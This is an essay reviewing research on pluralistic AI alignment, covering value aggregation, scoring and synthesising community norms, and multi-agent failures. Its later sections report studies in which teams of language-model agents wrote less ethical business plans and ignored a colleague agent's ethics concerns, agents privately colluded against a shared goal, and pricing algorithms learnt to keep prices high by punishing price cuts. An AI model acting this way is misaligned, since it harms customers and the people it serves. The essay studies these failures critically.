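In both studies a central algorithm sorts people into groups. In *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026), agents form the groups themselves. Each agent starts with its own weighting of the values, its own judgements of the options, and a limit on how much difference it will tolerate. It links to agents within that limit, who become its neighbours. In every round it moves partly towards its neighbours' positions and partly back towards its own original values, and it drops any neighbour who has moved too far away. Agents that remain linked end up sharing one value system, while an agent with no acceptable neighbours keeps its own.

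The researchers applied this to 876 people who had taken part in a 2020 consultation on energy policy in the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân. Participants had judged six options, and other researchers had inferred five values from their reasons. The lowest tolerance produced 45 groups, many of them containing one person, and higher tolerances produced eight, three and finally one. When there were eight groups, one group's favourite option was for the municipality to become the country's supplier of sustainable energy, while another group ranked that option last. The European survey data split into two groups at a middling tolerance, one of mostly eastern countries plus Italy and Portugal, and the other of mostly western countries.

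Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues report that members were better off under their method than under a single consensus from ℓp-regression. They measured this with the same utility function that their method maximises, so the comparison favours it. They set the tolerances from the spread of the data without asking anyone how far they would compromise. They also let every agent reach every other, so they did not test the promised privacy of a decentralised system.

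The method also relies on a choice of principle. In its utility function, the penalty for a disagreement is (distance ÷ (1 − importance))². Maximising the sum of utilities gives a weighted mean, in which each member's weight is 1 ÷ (1 − importance)². So when the group rates how safe each option is, a member who gives safety an importance of 0.6 has four times the weight of a member who gives it 0.2. That may be reasonable if people who care more also know more, but it gives everyone a motive to overstate how much they care.

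Using several value systems works well when each group can have its own outcome. A travel app can recommend fast routes to some people and comfortable ones to others, and Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that a municipality could use different policies in different districts. But some decisions have one outcome for everyone, such as whether Súdwest-Fryslân should become the national energy supplier. The groups must still agree on one answer, and the method only shows them more clearly where they disagree.

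### Deliberation

People can also change their minds when they hear each other's reasons, which a calculation from fixed values leaves out. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of a language-model mediator called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Members of a small group each wrote an opinion on a political question. The system drafted several group statements, predicted how each member would rank them, and put forward the winner of an election simulated from those rankings. Members then criticised the statement, and the system revised it.

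The studies involved 5,734 participants. In a comparison with human mediators, participants preferred the system's statements 56% of the time. Group members' views often moved closer together after the exchange. A virtual citizens' assembly representative of the United Kingdom's population produced similar results.

A preference of 56% is a modest lead, but it matters if the alternative is no mediation, since human mediators are scarce and slow. A larger concern is that participants wrote to the mediator and not to one another, whereas Habermas thought that people reach legitimate agreement by giving each other reasons. The process also still relies on aggregation, because a simulated election chooses the statement, and a different voting rule might choose a different one. People can also agree on wording without settling a practical dispute. Dario and the four parents might all sign "Everyone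 should contribute what they can" and still disagree about whether to block his next request.

According to *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), most methods for pluralistic alignment, the attempt to make AI respect diverse views, gather preferences from a group and turn them into a single choice. In an experiment by Koster and colleagues (2022), for instance, players of a small economic game voted by majority on redistribution policies they had experienced. The paper argues instead for many separate sources of authority over AI, following Ostrom's idea of polycentric governance. This arrangement would suit the two uHelp communities with different views of fairness, although people who belong to both would still need to know which rule applies.

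### Who is a member?

All these methods start from a list of members and treat their values as legitimate inputs. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, object to the assumption that those values are legitimate. They argue that an AI should first meet fixed requirements of competence, factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and adapt to people's differing values only within those limits. Where bribery is normal, they say, an AI that followed local preferences would help people arrange bribes. They add that people say they want honest AI but tend to reward answers that agree with them.

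That evidence supports requiring accuracy and honesty, because people endorse both when they think about them. Lawfulness is harder to justify in a community that considers its laws unjust. Kazeev and Phan reply that by lawfulness they mean applying rules predictably and equally, not that every statute is just. Even if a community accepts all four requirements, most of its disagreements will remain. For example, an honest and lawful agent still couldn't tell whether give and take should have an importance of 0.5 or 0.8.

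The list of members can matter more than the formula, because no choice of p can protect someone whose values are left out of the calculation. If the uHelp group leaves Dario out, the mean rises from 0.68 to 0.825 and the egalitarian result from 0.5 to 0.8. With p = 1, any value from 0.8 to 0.9 becomes equally good. The three rules then nearly agree, and a designer might mistake this for consensus.

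In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) argues that nobody can say whether an AI system is aligned without saying for whom. He adapts the economic theory of delegation, in which a principal hands a task to an agent who may have different aims or know more. He argues that misalignment can come from a badly specified objective, unequal information, or conflicts among the people whose interests are at stake. Fixing one doesn't fix the others, so a system could follow its objective perfectly and withhold no information, yet still serve one group at another's expense.

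LaCroix's example is predictive policing, in which software uses past arrests to forecast crime. If the arrest data are biased, the forecasts will be too, and the communities that suffer most from this are least able to correct the system. LaCroix uses "principal" more broadly than usual, to include people a system affects as well as those who own or use it. The narrower meaning is useful because it distinguishes people who can control a system from those who are only affected by it. A police department can change its instructions to the software or stop using it, but a resident whose street the software marks as dangerous cannot.

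uHelp has such people too. Ana's son has no account, though his safety depends on whom her agent chooses. An older neighbour without a smartphone may find that people who used to help her are now busy with requests from the app. Adding the boy and the neighbour to the list would require someone to speak for him and some way for her to take part. It would also require a decision about how much their values should weigh against those of members who do the work.

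LaCroix concludes that alignment is mainly a problem of governance, and that affected communities need ways to contest how others set a system's objectives and judge its results. His framework helps identify who is left out of these decisions, but it doesn't determine how much influence each affected person should have. The existing members can't settle this fairly by voting among themselves, because the people with the most reason to object would have no vote.

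## How can one tell whether a norm serves a value?

The single parents' norm of give and take was unfair to volunteers whom nobody picked, but it seemed fair until members lived under it. Sierra and colleagues therefore judge a norm by the states of the world it leads to, and they give a formula for doing so.

### Scoring a norm by its consequences

The model describes the world as a set of *states*. Each state is a snapshot of whatever matters, such as how much money each person has. A *transition* is a move from one state to another, caused by an action. A *path* is a chain of transitions and represents one possible history of the community.

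The model represents a value as a preference between two states. For a given person and value, the preference is a number from −1 to 1 that expresses how much better or worse the second state is than the first. Someone who values equality between women and men would give a positive number to a move from unequal pay to equal pay.

A norm changes the transitions between states, so the same action can lead to a different state. Without taxes, being paid adds a person's whole salary to her money. Under a 20% income tax, it adds only 80% of her salary. Nobody can avoid this tax, so it is more like the rules that uHelp's software enforces than the expectation that a volunteer will turn up.

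*Norm alignment* is how far life under a norm moves a community toward states that a given value prefers. Sierra and colleagues measure it as the average preference per transition, over all the paths that are possible under the norm:

norm alignment = (sum of the preferences for every transition in every path) ÷ (total number of transitions)

Even a small community has too many possible paths to list, so a program draws a random sample of paths of equal length. The result holds only for the person whose preferences went into it, so a score for the whole group first requires some form of aggregation.

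Suppose Ana and Biel hold 10 coins each, and over a year Ana earns 10 and Biel earns 30. Let equality be 1 minus the gap between them divided by their total wealth, so that it starts at 1. Compare a year without tax to a year in which a 20% income tax collects 8 coins and returns 4 to each of them:

| | No tax | 20% tax, shared equally |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth after a year (Ana, Biel) | 20, 40 | 22, 38 |
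| Equality after a year | 0.667 | 0.733 |
| Norm alignment (change from 1) | −0.333 | −0.267 |

The tax scores below zero, but equality would have fallen further without it. *Relative alignment* is the alignment of one norm minus that of another, and here it is −0.267 − (−0.333) = 0.067 in favour of the tax. The absolute score combines the norm's effect with that of everything else that happened during the year, in this case Biel's higher pay. A town council that rejected every norm with a negative score would reject this tax and end up with more inequality.

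### What the average hides

In this example, the preference between two states is the difference in how equal they are. That is a natural choice, since a property with a satisfaction between 0 and 1 gives differences between −1 and 1. But when a program adds up differences along a path, every state in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If u₀ to u₃ are the satisfactions of four successive states, then:

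(u₁ − u₀) + (u₂ − u₁) + (u₃ − u₂) = u₃ − u₀

The score depends only on the first and last states, so it leaves out any harm in between. Suppose the uHelp community is choosing between two norms and wants older members to be able to get help. Under one norm, monthly satisfaction of this value is 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6. Under the other it is 0.5, 0, 0, 0.6, because nobody helps older members for two months. Both norms score 0.033, which is the overall rise of 0.1 divided by the three month-to-month changes.

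Sierra and colleagues leave some refinements for later work. One is to measure how much preferences vary along a path, which would expose the two bad months. Another is to give the distant future more weight, but that would make matters worse here. The second norm would then beat the first, because its large recovery comes after its large fall.

Dividing by the number of transitions can also make a norm's relative alignment shrink while its advantage grows. If Ana and Biel go on earning the same amounts for ten years, equality ends at 0.619 with the tax and 0.524 without it. The tax's advantage has grown from 0.067 to 0.095, but its relative alignment has shrunk to 0.0095 because the formula spreads the advantage over ten transitions. Scores are therefore comparable only between norms that a program has run for the same length of time.

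*Value-Alignment Equilibrium in Multiagent Systems* (Montes and Sierra, 2020) avoids the cancellation by scoring each transition on the equality of the state it reaches, regardless of the previous state. If uHelp did the same, the first norm would average (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.6) ÷ 3 = 0.533 and the second only 0.2. However, the starting point now affects the score, so a norm introduced in a very unequal town would score poorly for years, however quickly it improved equality. Comparing its score with that of the same town under no norm removes most of this problem.

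### The same norm with different people

The formula gives every path the same weight. Sierra and colleagues assume this for simplicity and acknowledge that real transitions are not equally likely. The assumption can reverse the conclusion about whether a norm serves a value. Suppose a volunteer who turns up raises the satisfaction of a value by 0.2, and one who doesn't lowers it by 0.6. With equal weights, the average change is −0.2. If volunteers turn up 95% of the time, the average is 0.95 × 0.2 − 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.16.

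Equal weights also leave out the main purpose of most sanctions, which is to deter people from breaking norms. If the calculation fixes in advance how often people break a norm, a fine can affect the score only by transferring money.

The paper's test case is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 6 each if both cooperate and 3 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 9 and the other gets 0. This is a *social dilemma*, where each member gains by acting selfishly but all lose if everyone does. Sierra and colleagues compared three norms: no tax, a fixed tax of one third, and an incremental tax that takes nothing from winnings of 0 or 3, 3 from winnings of 6, and 5 from winnings of 9. The tax money leaves the game. The researchers simulated 20,000 games of ten rounds, in which players chose at random from the actions open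 to them.

They tried several definitions of equality, including one that looks only at a player's own gain. Under the strictest definition, the incremental tax came out best whenever one player always made the same choice and the other chose at random. The fixed tax tied with no tax because this definition uses the ratio of the gap between the players to the richer one's wealth, and taking a third from both leaves that ratio unchanged.

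The winning tax is less attractive given what the players receive. If one player always cooperates and the other chooses at random, the incremental tax cuts the cooperator's average winnings from 3 to 1.5 a round, and the other player's from 7.5 to 3.5. Both are much poorer, yet the gap between them, as a fraction of the richer player's winnings, shrinks only from 0.60 to 0.57. The tax also removes the benefit of mutual cooperation, since two cooperators earn 3 each after tax, the same as two defectors. Real players would notice this and probably cooperate less, but players who choose at random cannot respond to it.

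When both players chose at random, none of the norms did better than the others. So how well the same tax served the same value depended on who was playing.

Montes and Sierra studied this dependence by varying the players' behavior in the same game without a tax. They define an *alignment equilibrium* as a set of strategies in which no player can raise the score for her own value by changing her strategy alone. In one version, each player cooperates with a fixed probability. If one player cares about personal gain and the other about equality, the first does best by always defecting. The second then gets the most equality by always defecting too, so each earns 3 a round. The second player's pursuit of equality therefore helps keep both players' earnings low, since they would be just as equal if both cooperated, and each would earn 6 a round.

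In another version, one player could use *tit-for-tat*, copying the other player's last move. When that player cared about equality and the other cared about gain, they settled into steady cooperation. Their values were the same as before, but one player could now make cooperation worthwhile for the other.

### Searching for the rules that serve a value best

A community usually starts from a value and needs norms that serve it. *Value-Guided Synthesis of Parametric Normative Systems* (Montes and Sierra, 2021) presents a program that searches for such norms, and *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems* (Montes and Sierra, 2022) extends the method.

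The test case is a simulated society of 200 people whose wealth starts between 0 and 100. At every step, each person pays a share of her wealth into a common fund, which grows by 5% and then goes back to the population. Ten people always try to evade the tax. Four norms govern the society, and the program has to choose their numbers: the tax rate for each fifth of the population, from poorest to richest; the share of the fund that each fifth gets back; the chance of catching an evader; and the extra fine for those who are caught. The researchers capped the chance of catching an evader at one half because real tax authorities also struggle to catch them.

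It does so with a genetic algorithm. The program starts with 100 random sets of rules, simulates each one 500 times for ten steps, and combines the better ones into new candidates. It scores each set only by the society's final state. The researchers acknowledge that this ignores how the society got there, so the two months without help in the earlier example would not affect the score here either.

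Equality is 1 minus twice the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality that runs from 0 for perfect equality to 1. Fairness here means only that tax evaders should end up poor. Its score is twice the share of evaders in the poorest fifth, minus 1. The table shows what the program found, with the figures for each fifth of the population listed from poorest to richest. The last column comes from a search for rules that made the lower of the two scores as high as possible.

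| | No rules | Best for equality | Best for fairness | Best for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax rates (%) | 0 | 20, 29, 26, 35, 27 | 1, 30, 37, 72, 66 | 4, 60, 74, 33, 58 |
| Shares of the fund returned (%) | 20 each | 20, 22, 19, 26, 13 | 2, 23, 42, 24, 9 | 3, 37, 35, 16, 9 |
| Chance of catching an evader | 0 | 44% | 45% | 45% |
| Extra fine | 0 | 61% | 56% | 85% |
| Equality score | 0.34 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
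| Fairness score | −0.59 | −0.28 | 0.93 | 0.74 |

The rules for fairness work in a way that few legislators would have thought of. Evaders who escape detection rise into the richest groups, so the rules tax those groups heavily and give much of the money to the middle, where most people are honest. They hardly tax the poorest group but return almost nothing to it, so evaders who fall into it stay there. These rules also push many honest people into the lower half of the wealth range. The fairness score is still 0.93, because its formula counts only evaders.

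The word "optimal" in the title of the 2022 paper needs some caution. The program stopped as soon as it found rules that scored above 0.9, so better rules for equality alone or fairness alone may well exist. Also, the ten simulated evaders always evade and the other 190 people always pay, whatever the rates and fines are. In a real town, a tax that took 72% of people's wealth at every step would lead many of them to hide their money or leave. High taxes even have a slight advantage in the model, because money in the common fund grows while money that people keep does not. Montes and Sierra kept the agents simple to focus on the search, and they expect the best rules to depend on who is in the society and how its members reason.

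### How much each norm contributes

Once a program has found a set of norms that works, Montes and Sierra use the *Shapley value*, a method from game theory for dividing the proceeds of joint work, to find which norms matter. The program adds the norms one at a time, in every possible order, and records how much the score rises with each addition. A norm's Shapley value is its average contribution over all the orders.

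Suppose catching evaders raises fairness by 0.2 on its own, fining them does nothing on its own, and the two together raise it by 0.6. If catching comes first, it contributes 0.2 and the fine contributes 0.4. If the fine comes first, it contributes nothing and catching contributes 0.6. The averages are 0.4 for catching and 0.2 for the fine, which add up to 0.6.

In the simulated society, the rules for equality raise the score from 0.34 to 0.95, a gain of 0.61. The 2022 paper divides the gains as follows:

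| Norm | Share of the gain in equality | Share of the gain in fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Tax rates | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Return of the fund | 0.03 | 0.45 |
| Catching evaders | 0.07 | 0.46 |
| Fines | 0.01 | 0.42 |

On these figures, collecting taxes produces almost all of the equality. Montes and Sierra conclude that the spread of wealth shrinks when people pay their taxes, before they get anything back. In the 2021 paper they add that returning the money in roughly equal parts only shifts everyone's wealth upwards.

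This reading is mistaken. If two people have 20 and 80 coins, the gap between them is 60% of their total wealth. A 25% tax leaves them with 15 and 60, and the gap is still 60% of the total. Returning the 25 coins in equal parts gives them 27.5 and 72.5, and the gap falls to 45%, so the whole improvement comes from the return. The Gini index behaves the same way because it also measures differences relative to average wealth. The tax rates in the rules for equality rise a little with wealth, so collection helps somewhat, but it cannot explain most of the gain.

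The Shapley value of the return is so low because the program removes a norm by replacing its numbers with those of a baseline in which nothing changes, and that baseline already returns the fund in equal fifths. The rules for equality also return it in nearly equal parts, so replacing them makes little difference. The 0.03 therefore measures only the advantage of these particular shares over equal ones. A finance minister who read it as the importance of returning the money might stop returning it, which would reduce equality.

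The method is still useful if people choose the baseline carefully and state it next to the results. It also helps to check that the Shapley values add up to the total gain, as they must. Montes and Sierra report that theirs do, but for a third search, which combined equality and fairness into one score, their printed values add up to 0.83 and their printed total is 0.88, so at least one printed figure is probably wrong.

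### Whether one set of norms can serve two values

The rules for equality leave fairness at −0.28, and some evaders end up among the richest people. The rules for fairness leave equality higher, at 0.60. Pursuing one value can therefore harm another, even when pursuing the second does not harm the first.

Montes and Sierra call a set of values *compatible to degree d* under some norms if those norms score at least d on every value, so the lowest score sets the degree. The degree is −0.28 under the rules for equality and 0.60 under the rules for fairness. A search for the highest possible degree found norms that score 0.74 on both values. These norms split the population into a richer and a poorer group, with all the evaders in the poorer one. Searching instead for the highest product of the two scores gave 0.71 for equality and 0.88 for fairness, which some people would prefer.

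Equality and fairness need not conflict in this model, because "poor" means being in the poorest fifth, however small the difference in money. If every honest person had 50 coins and every evader had 49, both scores would be almost perfect. The limit of 0.74 may therefore come from the search or from the available rules. *Multi-Value Alignment in Normative Multi-Agent System* (Riad, Renan de Carvalho and Golpayegani, 2022) reports rules for a close variant of the same society that scored above 0.999 on equality and also had the highest fairness score in its results. Its fairness scores go up to 7, although the printed formula should not exceed 1, so the two studies' fairness figures are not comparable. Even so, the result suggests that the two values hardly conflict as these studies define them.

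The main contribution of Riad and colleagues is to search for rules that serve several values at once, without first combining the values. Their program returns a set of trade-offs in which no value can improve unless another gets worse. They assigned equality to the government and gave most of the wealth groups a value of their own. The middle group wanted evaders to be poor, the richest wanted the largest share of all wealth, and the poorest wanted a low tax rate. The rules best for equality taxed the poorest group at about 1% and left the richest fifth with 20% of the wealth, while the rules best for the richest group taxed the poorest at about 98% and gave the richest fifth 99.9%.

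Both results belong to the set of trade-offs, because each is the best possible for somebody. The set shows what is lost with each choice, but the community still has to choose. Riad and colleagues leave that to a decision-maker who ranks the values, which again raises the question of whose ranking should count.

### Ranking norms without a simulation

All these methods need a simulation and a formula for each value. *A Qualitative Approach to Composing Value-Aligned Norm Systems* (Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2020) describes a method that needs neither. A decision-maker lists the possible norms, states which values each one promotes, and ranks the values. She also states which norms exclude or duplicate each other.

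The example is an airport border. One norm lets everybody cross freely, which promotes free movement. The others require travellers to show an identity card or a passport, pass a security check, or fill in a customs form, and these promote safety. The method uses the ranking of values to rank single norms, and then all sets of norms. It chooses the highest set that contains no conflicts or duplicates. If free movement ranks first, it chooses free crossing alone, since that norm is incompatible with all the checks.

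This avoids inventing numbers. An earlier version of the method, which used numbers, could favour a less important value because more norms promoted it. But the decision-maker must know at the outset which norm promotes which value, and that is usually the hardest thing to find out. The single parents would have listed the norm of give and take under fairness, and the method would not have revealed the problem of the volunteers whom nobody picked.

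The method also doesn't allow two norms that exclude each other to promote the same value. This matters for communities like uHelp, because the parents and the group that helps older people held opposite norms about asking for help, both in the name of fairness. Serramia and colleagues could represent this only by splitting fairness into two values. The approach suits a setting like the border, where people agree on what each rule is for but disagree about priorities.

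### Simulating real policies

Aguilera, Montes and colleagues (2024) studied policies closer to the decisions of an actual city than tax rules in an invented society. In *Can Poverty Be Reduced by Acting on Discrimination?*, they simulated Barcelona using real demographic data and tested poverty policies that were either in force or under discussion in parliament. With help from charities that work with poor people, they sorted the policies into those that discriminate against the poor and those that do not. In the simulation, discrimination was associated with higher wealth inequality.

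The model simulates real policies, so legislators could use one like it to compare bills before a vote. It gives weaker evidence of a link between discrimination and inequality in the real world, because its designers decided how the simulated residents behave, and different assumptions could give a different result. The model also measures inequality, which can rise while poverty falls. A city could test the model by simulating a policy it adopted ten years ago and comparing the result with what happened.

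### Letting people live under the rules and vote

In the experiment from *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster et al., 2022), mentioned earlier, people played an investment game online in groups of four. Every player received some coins, and in most games one player received more than the other three. In each of ten rounds, the players decided how much to put into a common fund. The fund grew by 60%, and a rule then divided it among them. Players tried two rules and voted on which one to use again. The experiment therefore needed no formula for fairness and no guess about how people respond.

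The researchers first recorded how people played and voted under various rules. They trained simulated players to imitate this behaviour, then had a program improve a rule by trial and error to win as many of the simulated players' votes as possible. When they tested the rule on new people, it won a majority against each of three standard alternatives: dividing the fund equally, paying players in proportion to the coins they put in, and paying them in proportion to the fraction of their own coins they put in. The program's rule was closest to the last. It rewarded a poor player who gave most of what she had, and returned almost nothing to players who gave less than about half of their coins.

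This design addresses several of the weaknesses described above. The simulated players respond to the rules as people did in earlier games, so a rule that discourages contributions loses votes. The final test does not rely on the simulation. Voters have also experienced every round, and those who suffered in the middle of the game can vote against the rule for that reason, even if the game ended well. A norm alignment score that uses only the start and end of the game would not reflect that suffering.

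But a vote doesn't reveal which value a rule serves, since a player may choose a rule because it is fair or because it paid her more. When three of the four players start with less, they can outvote the richer player every time, and Koster and colleagues recognise the danger that a majority may override a minority. The players were also strangers playing short games for small stakes. Neighbours who have to go on living together might vote differently.

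Researchers can combine the two approaches by using the records of such games to calculate how equal the players were after each round and comparing that with the votes. If people reject a rule that scores well on equality, either the formula misses something they care about or they care more about something else, and the researchers can ask them which.

The result of any such test also depends on who takes part. If uHelp's members tried out a norm that rewards offers of help and voted for it, they would have to test it again once AI agents began making some of the offers.

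## If every agent serves its own user well, is the community aligned?

In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) argues that giving Ana and Biel each an AI agent that does exactly what its user wants doesn't necessarily make them both better off. Even if a developer has aligned a single AI system with a target everyone accepts, he says, several such systems can still produce a bad result together. He adds that aligning the group wouldn't be enough either, because the group has to deal with people, institutions and changing incentives. In his words, "Alignment does not compose", so people have to establish it again at each level.

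### Two loyal assistants

Suppose each agent decides every week, without knowing the other's choice, whether to offer some of its principal's time to the other household. The table shows both principals' scores for the week, with Ana's first.

| | Biel's agent helps | Biel's agent withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's agent helps | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Ana's agent withholds | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Biel's agent helps, Ana gets 5 when her agent withholds and 3 when it helps. If Biel's agent withholds, she gets 1 when her agent withholds and 0 when it helps. Withholding is better for Ana either way, and the same is true for Biel. Two loyal agents therefore both withhold, and Ana and Biel get 1 each instead of the 3 each they would get if both agents helped. Neither agent has made a mistake or disobeyed anyone. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the game in the earlier tax simulations, and *GT-HarmBench*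 (2026) uses the same kind of game to test AI models.

One such case proves that serving each user well doesn't guarantee a good result for the group. But the proof depends on what the scores include. If they cover only time and convenience, an agent that maximises Ana's score may be failing her, because she may also care whether Biel has a bad week. A defender of ordinary alignment could say that these agents serve their users' convenience rather than their values, and that properly aligned agents would help. Whether that is right depends on how much Ana cares about Biel, which we can quantify in the example once the agents have a way to count other people's interests.

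### Groups that share a goal

The example also can't show how often groups of well-trained agents go wrong. Großmann cites several studies of this but acknowledges that none shows the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted.

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing this directly. The researchers, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, gave the same tasks to one copy of its model Claude Opus 4.1 and to teams of copies with different roles. In ten tasks, the agents acted as consultants and wrote a business plan, in situations modelled on cases where US agencies had taken action against a company. In two others, they wrote software, such as a news recommender in a setting where false stories drew more views.

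The teams did better than single agents on business goals but worse on ethics, which for the business plans meant following the principles Anthropic uses to train Claude. On a scale from 0 to 1, human raters gave the teams' plans an average ethics score of 0.38 and the single agents' plans 0.72. Single agents also refused more tasks, but this explains only about 22% of the gap in the automated scores.

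The transcripts suggest that this happened because agents with narrow jobs, such as making financial projections, did them without considering ethics and ignored another agent's emails when it raised a concern. They later stopped writing to it. Unlike Ana's and Biel's agents, these agents all worked for the same client, so their interests did not conflict, but none of them took responsibility for the whole plan.

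De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, studied groups with no task at all. Copies of a model took turns choosing between two opinions after seeing what all the others had chosen. The chance of choosing the first opinion closely followed this formula:

chance = ½ × (1 + tanh(c × (m + h)))

Here m is the first opinion's lead in the group, from −1 to 1, h is the model's own leaning, and c is how strongly it follows the majority. The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. With c = 2 and h = 0.1, an agent that sees an even split chooses the first opinion 60% of the time. Yet if nearly everyone starts with the second opinion, more than 95% of the group will keep it.

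For Gemma 3 27B, more than 60% of about 100 pairs of opinions could trap a group in this way. The choice between renewable energy and fossil fuels could not trap a group, and another model, Llama 3.1 8B, escaped from a position that trapped Gemma. The study is good evidence that a group can settle on a position its members lean against, but weaker evidence about values, because "aligned" here only means following the model's default opinion, which nobody chose as a standard.

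Großmann uses predictive policing to illustrate the step from groups to society. Ensign and colleagues (2018) showed that sending more police to an area produces more recorded crime there, which leads the system to send still more police, even if the records are accurate wherever police patrol. A check before release could miss this, because the system changes the data it later learns from. This is a reason to add checks at each level while keeping the earlier ones, just as engineers test bolts before they test a bridge. Großmann agrees that alignment is still an important way to control risk.

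### A weight on the group's welfare

One possible remedy is to make each agent count the interests of the others. Mumcu and Yilmaz (2026), in *Socially-Weighted Alignment*, propose that an agent should maximise:

(1 − w) × its own score + w × the group's average score

At w = 0 the agent considers only its own score, and at w = 1 only the group's average.

They apply this to n agents that share a limited resource, such as a cap on requests to an online service. An agent gains 1 for each unit it takes. Once total demand exceeds capacity, each further unit also causes a loss of β, which the agents share equally. With five agents and β = 1.6, an agent that takes one more unit bears a fifth of the loss, so it gains 1 − 0.32 = 0.68. The group loses 0.6, an average of 0.12 per agent. If the agents give no weight to the group's interests, they all keep taking more.

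With the weight, the value of taking another unit becomes 0.68 × (1 − w) − 0.12 × w, which falls to zero at w = 0.85. The general condition for agents to stop adding to an overload is:

w ≥ (n − β) ÷ (n − 1)

The theory therefore predicts a sudden change at the threshold, and a weight slightly below it brings no benefit. If overload does more damage, a smaller weight is enough. At β = 3, the threshold for five agents is 0.5.

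The threshold for w rises with group size and is 0.994 for 100 agents when β = 1.6. That is less extreme than it looks, because w applies to an average in which each member counts for little. At the threshold, the agent counts each other member's interests at 53% of its own user's in a group of five, and at 62% in a group of 100. Together, though, the 99 other people in the larger group still far outweigh the user.

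Mumcu and Yilmaz tested the prediction with five agents over 20 steps, using five small language models in turn. Overload was common at low weights and fell sharply near 0.85, though it fell more gradually for some models. When they raised β to 3 with one of the models, overload stopped at a weight of 0.5, as predicted.

The models only proposed requests. A formula then scored the requests and selected one, using the known capacity and an estimate of what the other agents would take. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a language model can judge the group's welfare by itself. The formula for an agent's own score also left out that agent's share of the overload cost, so the threshold depended on the largest request allowed. If the largest request was 10 and the group score was divided by capacity, the threshold should have been about 0.77 for β = 1.6. The results support a sharp change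 at a high weight better than they support the exact threshold.

### What the weight costs a user

The same rule applies to Ana and Biel. If Biel's agent helps, helping is worth 3 to Ana's agent at any weight, because both principals get 3. Withholding is worth (1 − w) × 5 + w × 2.5, which equals 5 − 2.5w, so helping is at least as good only when w is 0.8 or more. If Biel's agent withholds, helping is worth 2.5w and withholding is worth 1, so helping is at least as good when w is 0.4 or more.

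At w = 0.8, Ana's agent counts Biel's score two-thirds as much as hers. So the defender's reply that properly aligned agents would help each other holds only if Ana and Biel care about each other's week at least two-thirds as much as their own. That is a lot to expect of neighbours, and even more to expect of strangers.

When the weight is between 0.4 and 0.8, each agent does best by doing the opposite of the other. One helps and the other withholds, and their principals get 0 and 5. The total is higher than when both withhold and each principal gets 1, but a community that cares about fairness might prefer the equal outcome. A moderate weight could therefore make the community less equal than no weight.

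A weight also makes an agent less loyal to its user. If Ana's agent has a weight of 0.9 and Biel's has none, hers helps every week and his never does, so she gets 0 when a purely loyal agent would have got her 1. Even if Biel's agent always helped, she would do better with a purely loyal agent, getting 5 instead of 3. Choosing between agents therefore puts Ana and Biel in the same dilemma as before, and a company could attract customers by selling agents with lower weights. Ana could also fairly complain if nobody had told her that her agent would give up her Saturdays for people she has never met.

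An agent could limit this loss by lowering its weight on total welfare when others stop cooperating. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) describes language models as playing this way. Their weight drops almost to zero as soon as another player deviates, so with such an agent Ana would lose only one week. But the weight also shrinks steadily as the last round approaches. If it started at 1 and worked like w in this example, it would fall below 0.8 after a fifth of the game.

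### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Having agents give weight to the group's welfare suits some failures better than others. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) distinguish three types of failure in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. In *miscoordination*, agents with the same goal fail to cooperate. In *conflict*, agents whose goals differ but overlap fail to cooperate. In *collusion*, agents cooperate where people want them to compete.

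To study miscoordination, researchers trained one language model on the American rule of pulling to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on an Indian convention of pulling to the left. Together the models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while models without this training failed in 2 of 40. Giving more weight to the other driver's welfare wouldn't have helped, because both models already had the goal of letting the vehicle through but lacked a common rule for doing it.

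Ana and Biel's dilemma is a case of conflict. Hammond and colleagues give the example of an assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later. If many assistants did this, people would be unable to book tables that then went unused. In this case, it could help if the assistants gave some weight to other diners' interests.

The same remedy can do harm when agents could collude. If the pricing agents of two competing shops each gave full weight to the shops' average profit, they would charge the monopoly price. Customers would pay more, but the average doesn't include their welfare. The result depends on who counts as a member of the group, as it does when a community combines its members' values.

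Agents with a common goal can also collude against it. *Colosseum* (2026) offers a way to audit teams of language-model agents for this. According to Großmann's summary of the findings, when the agents could talk privately, some pursued other goals and the group did worse, even without instructions to collude. Großmann also notes that the agents didn't always act on their talk of colluding.

### Pricing agents

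Pricing agents can keep prices high even if they give no weight to each other's profit. Suppose two shops face the scores in Ana and Biel's table, with a high price in place of helping and a low price in place of withholding. Both choose the low price if they set prices only once. When they set prices repeatedly, one shop can respond to a price cut with two rounds of low prices before raising its price again. The shop that cut its price then earns 5 + 1 + 1 = 7 over three rounds, instead of the 9 it would have earned by keeping its price high.

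*Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) describes how Calvano and colleagues (2020) found this pattern in a simulated market. The sellers were programs that used Q-learning, a method of learning from the results of past choices. Prices settled above the competitive level, and the programs learnt to punish a price cut and then return to the high price.

There is also evidence from German petrol stations, which began to adopt pricing algorithms widely in 2017. According to research that Hammond and colleagues summarise, this raised margins over the wholesale price by 9% at stations with competitors, and by 28% in markets with two competitors. *Who Leads and Who Collects* adds that, in later research on these two-firm markets, margins rose only after both firms had adopted the software. This makes it less likely that margins rose because the software predicted demand better, since a single adopter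 should then have gained too. It doesn't prove that the algorithms learnt to punish price cuts as the simulated ones did.

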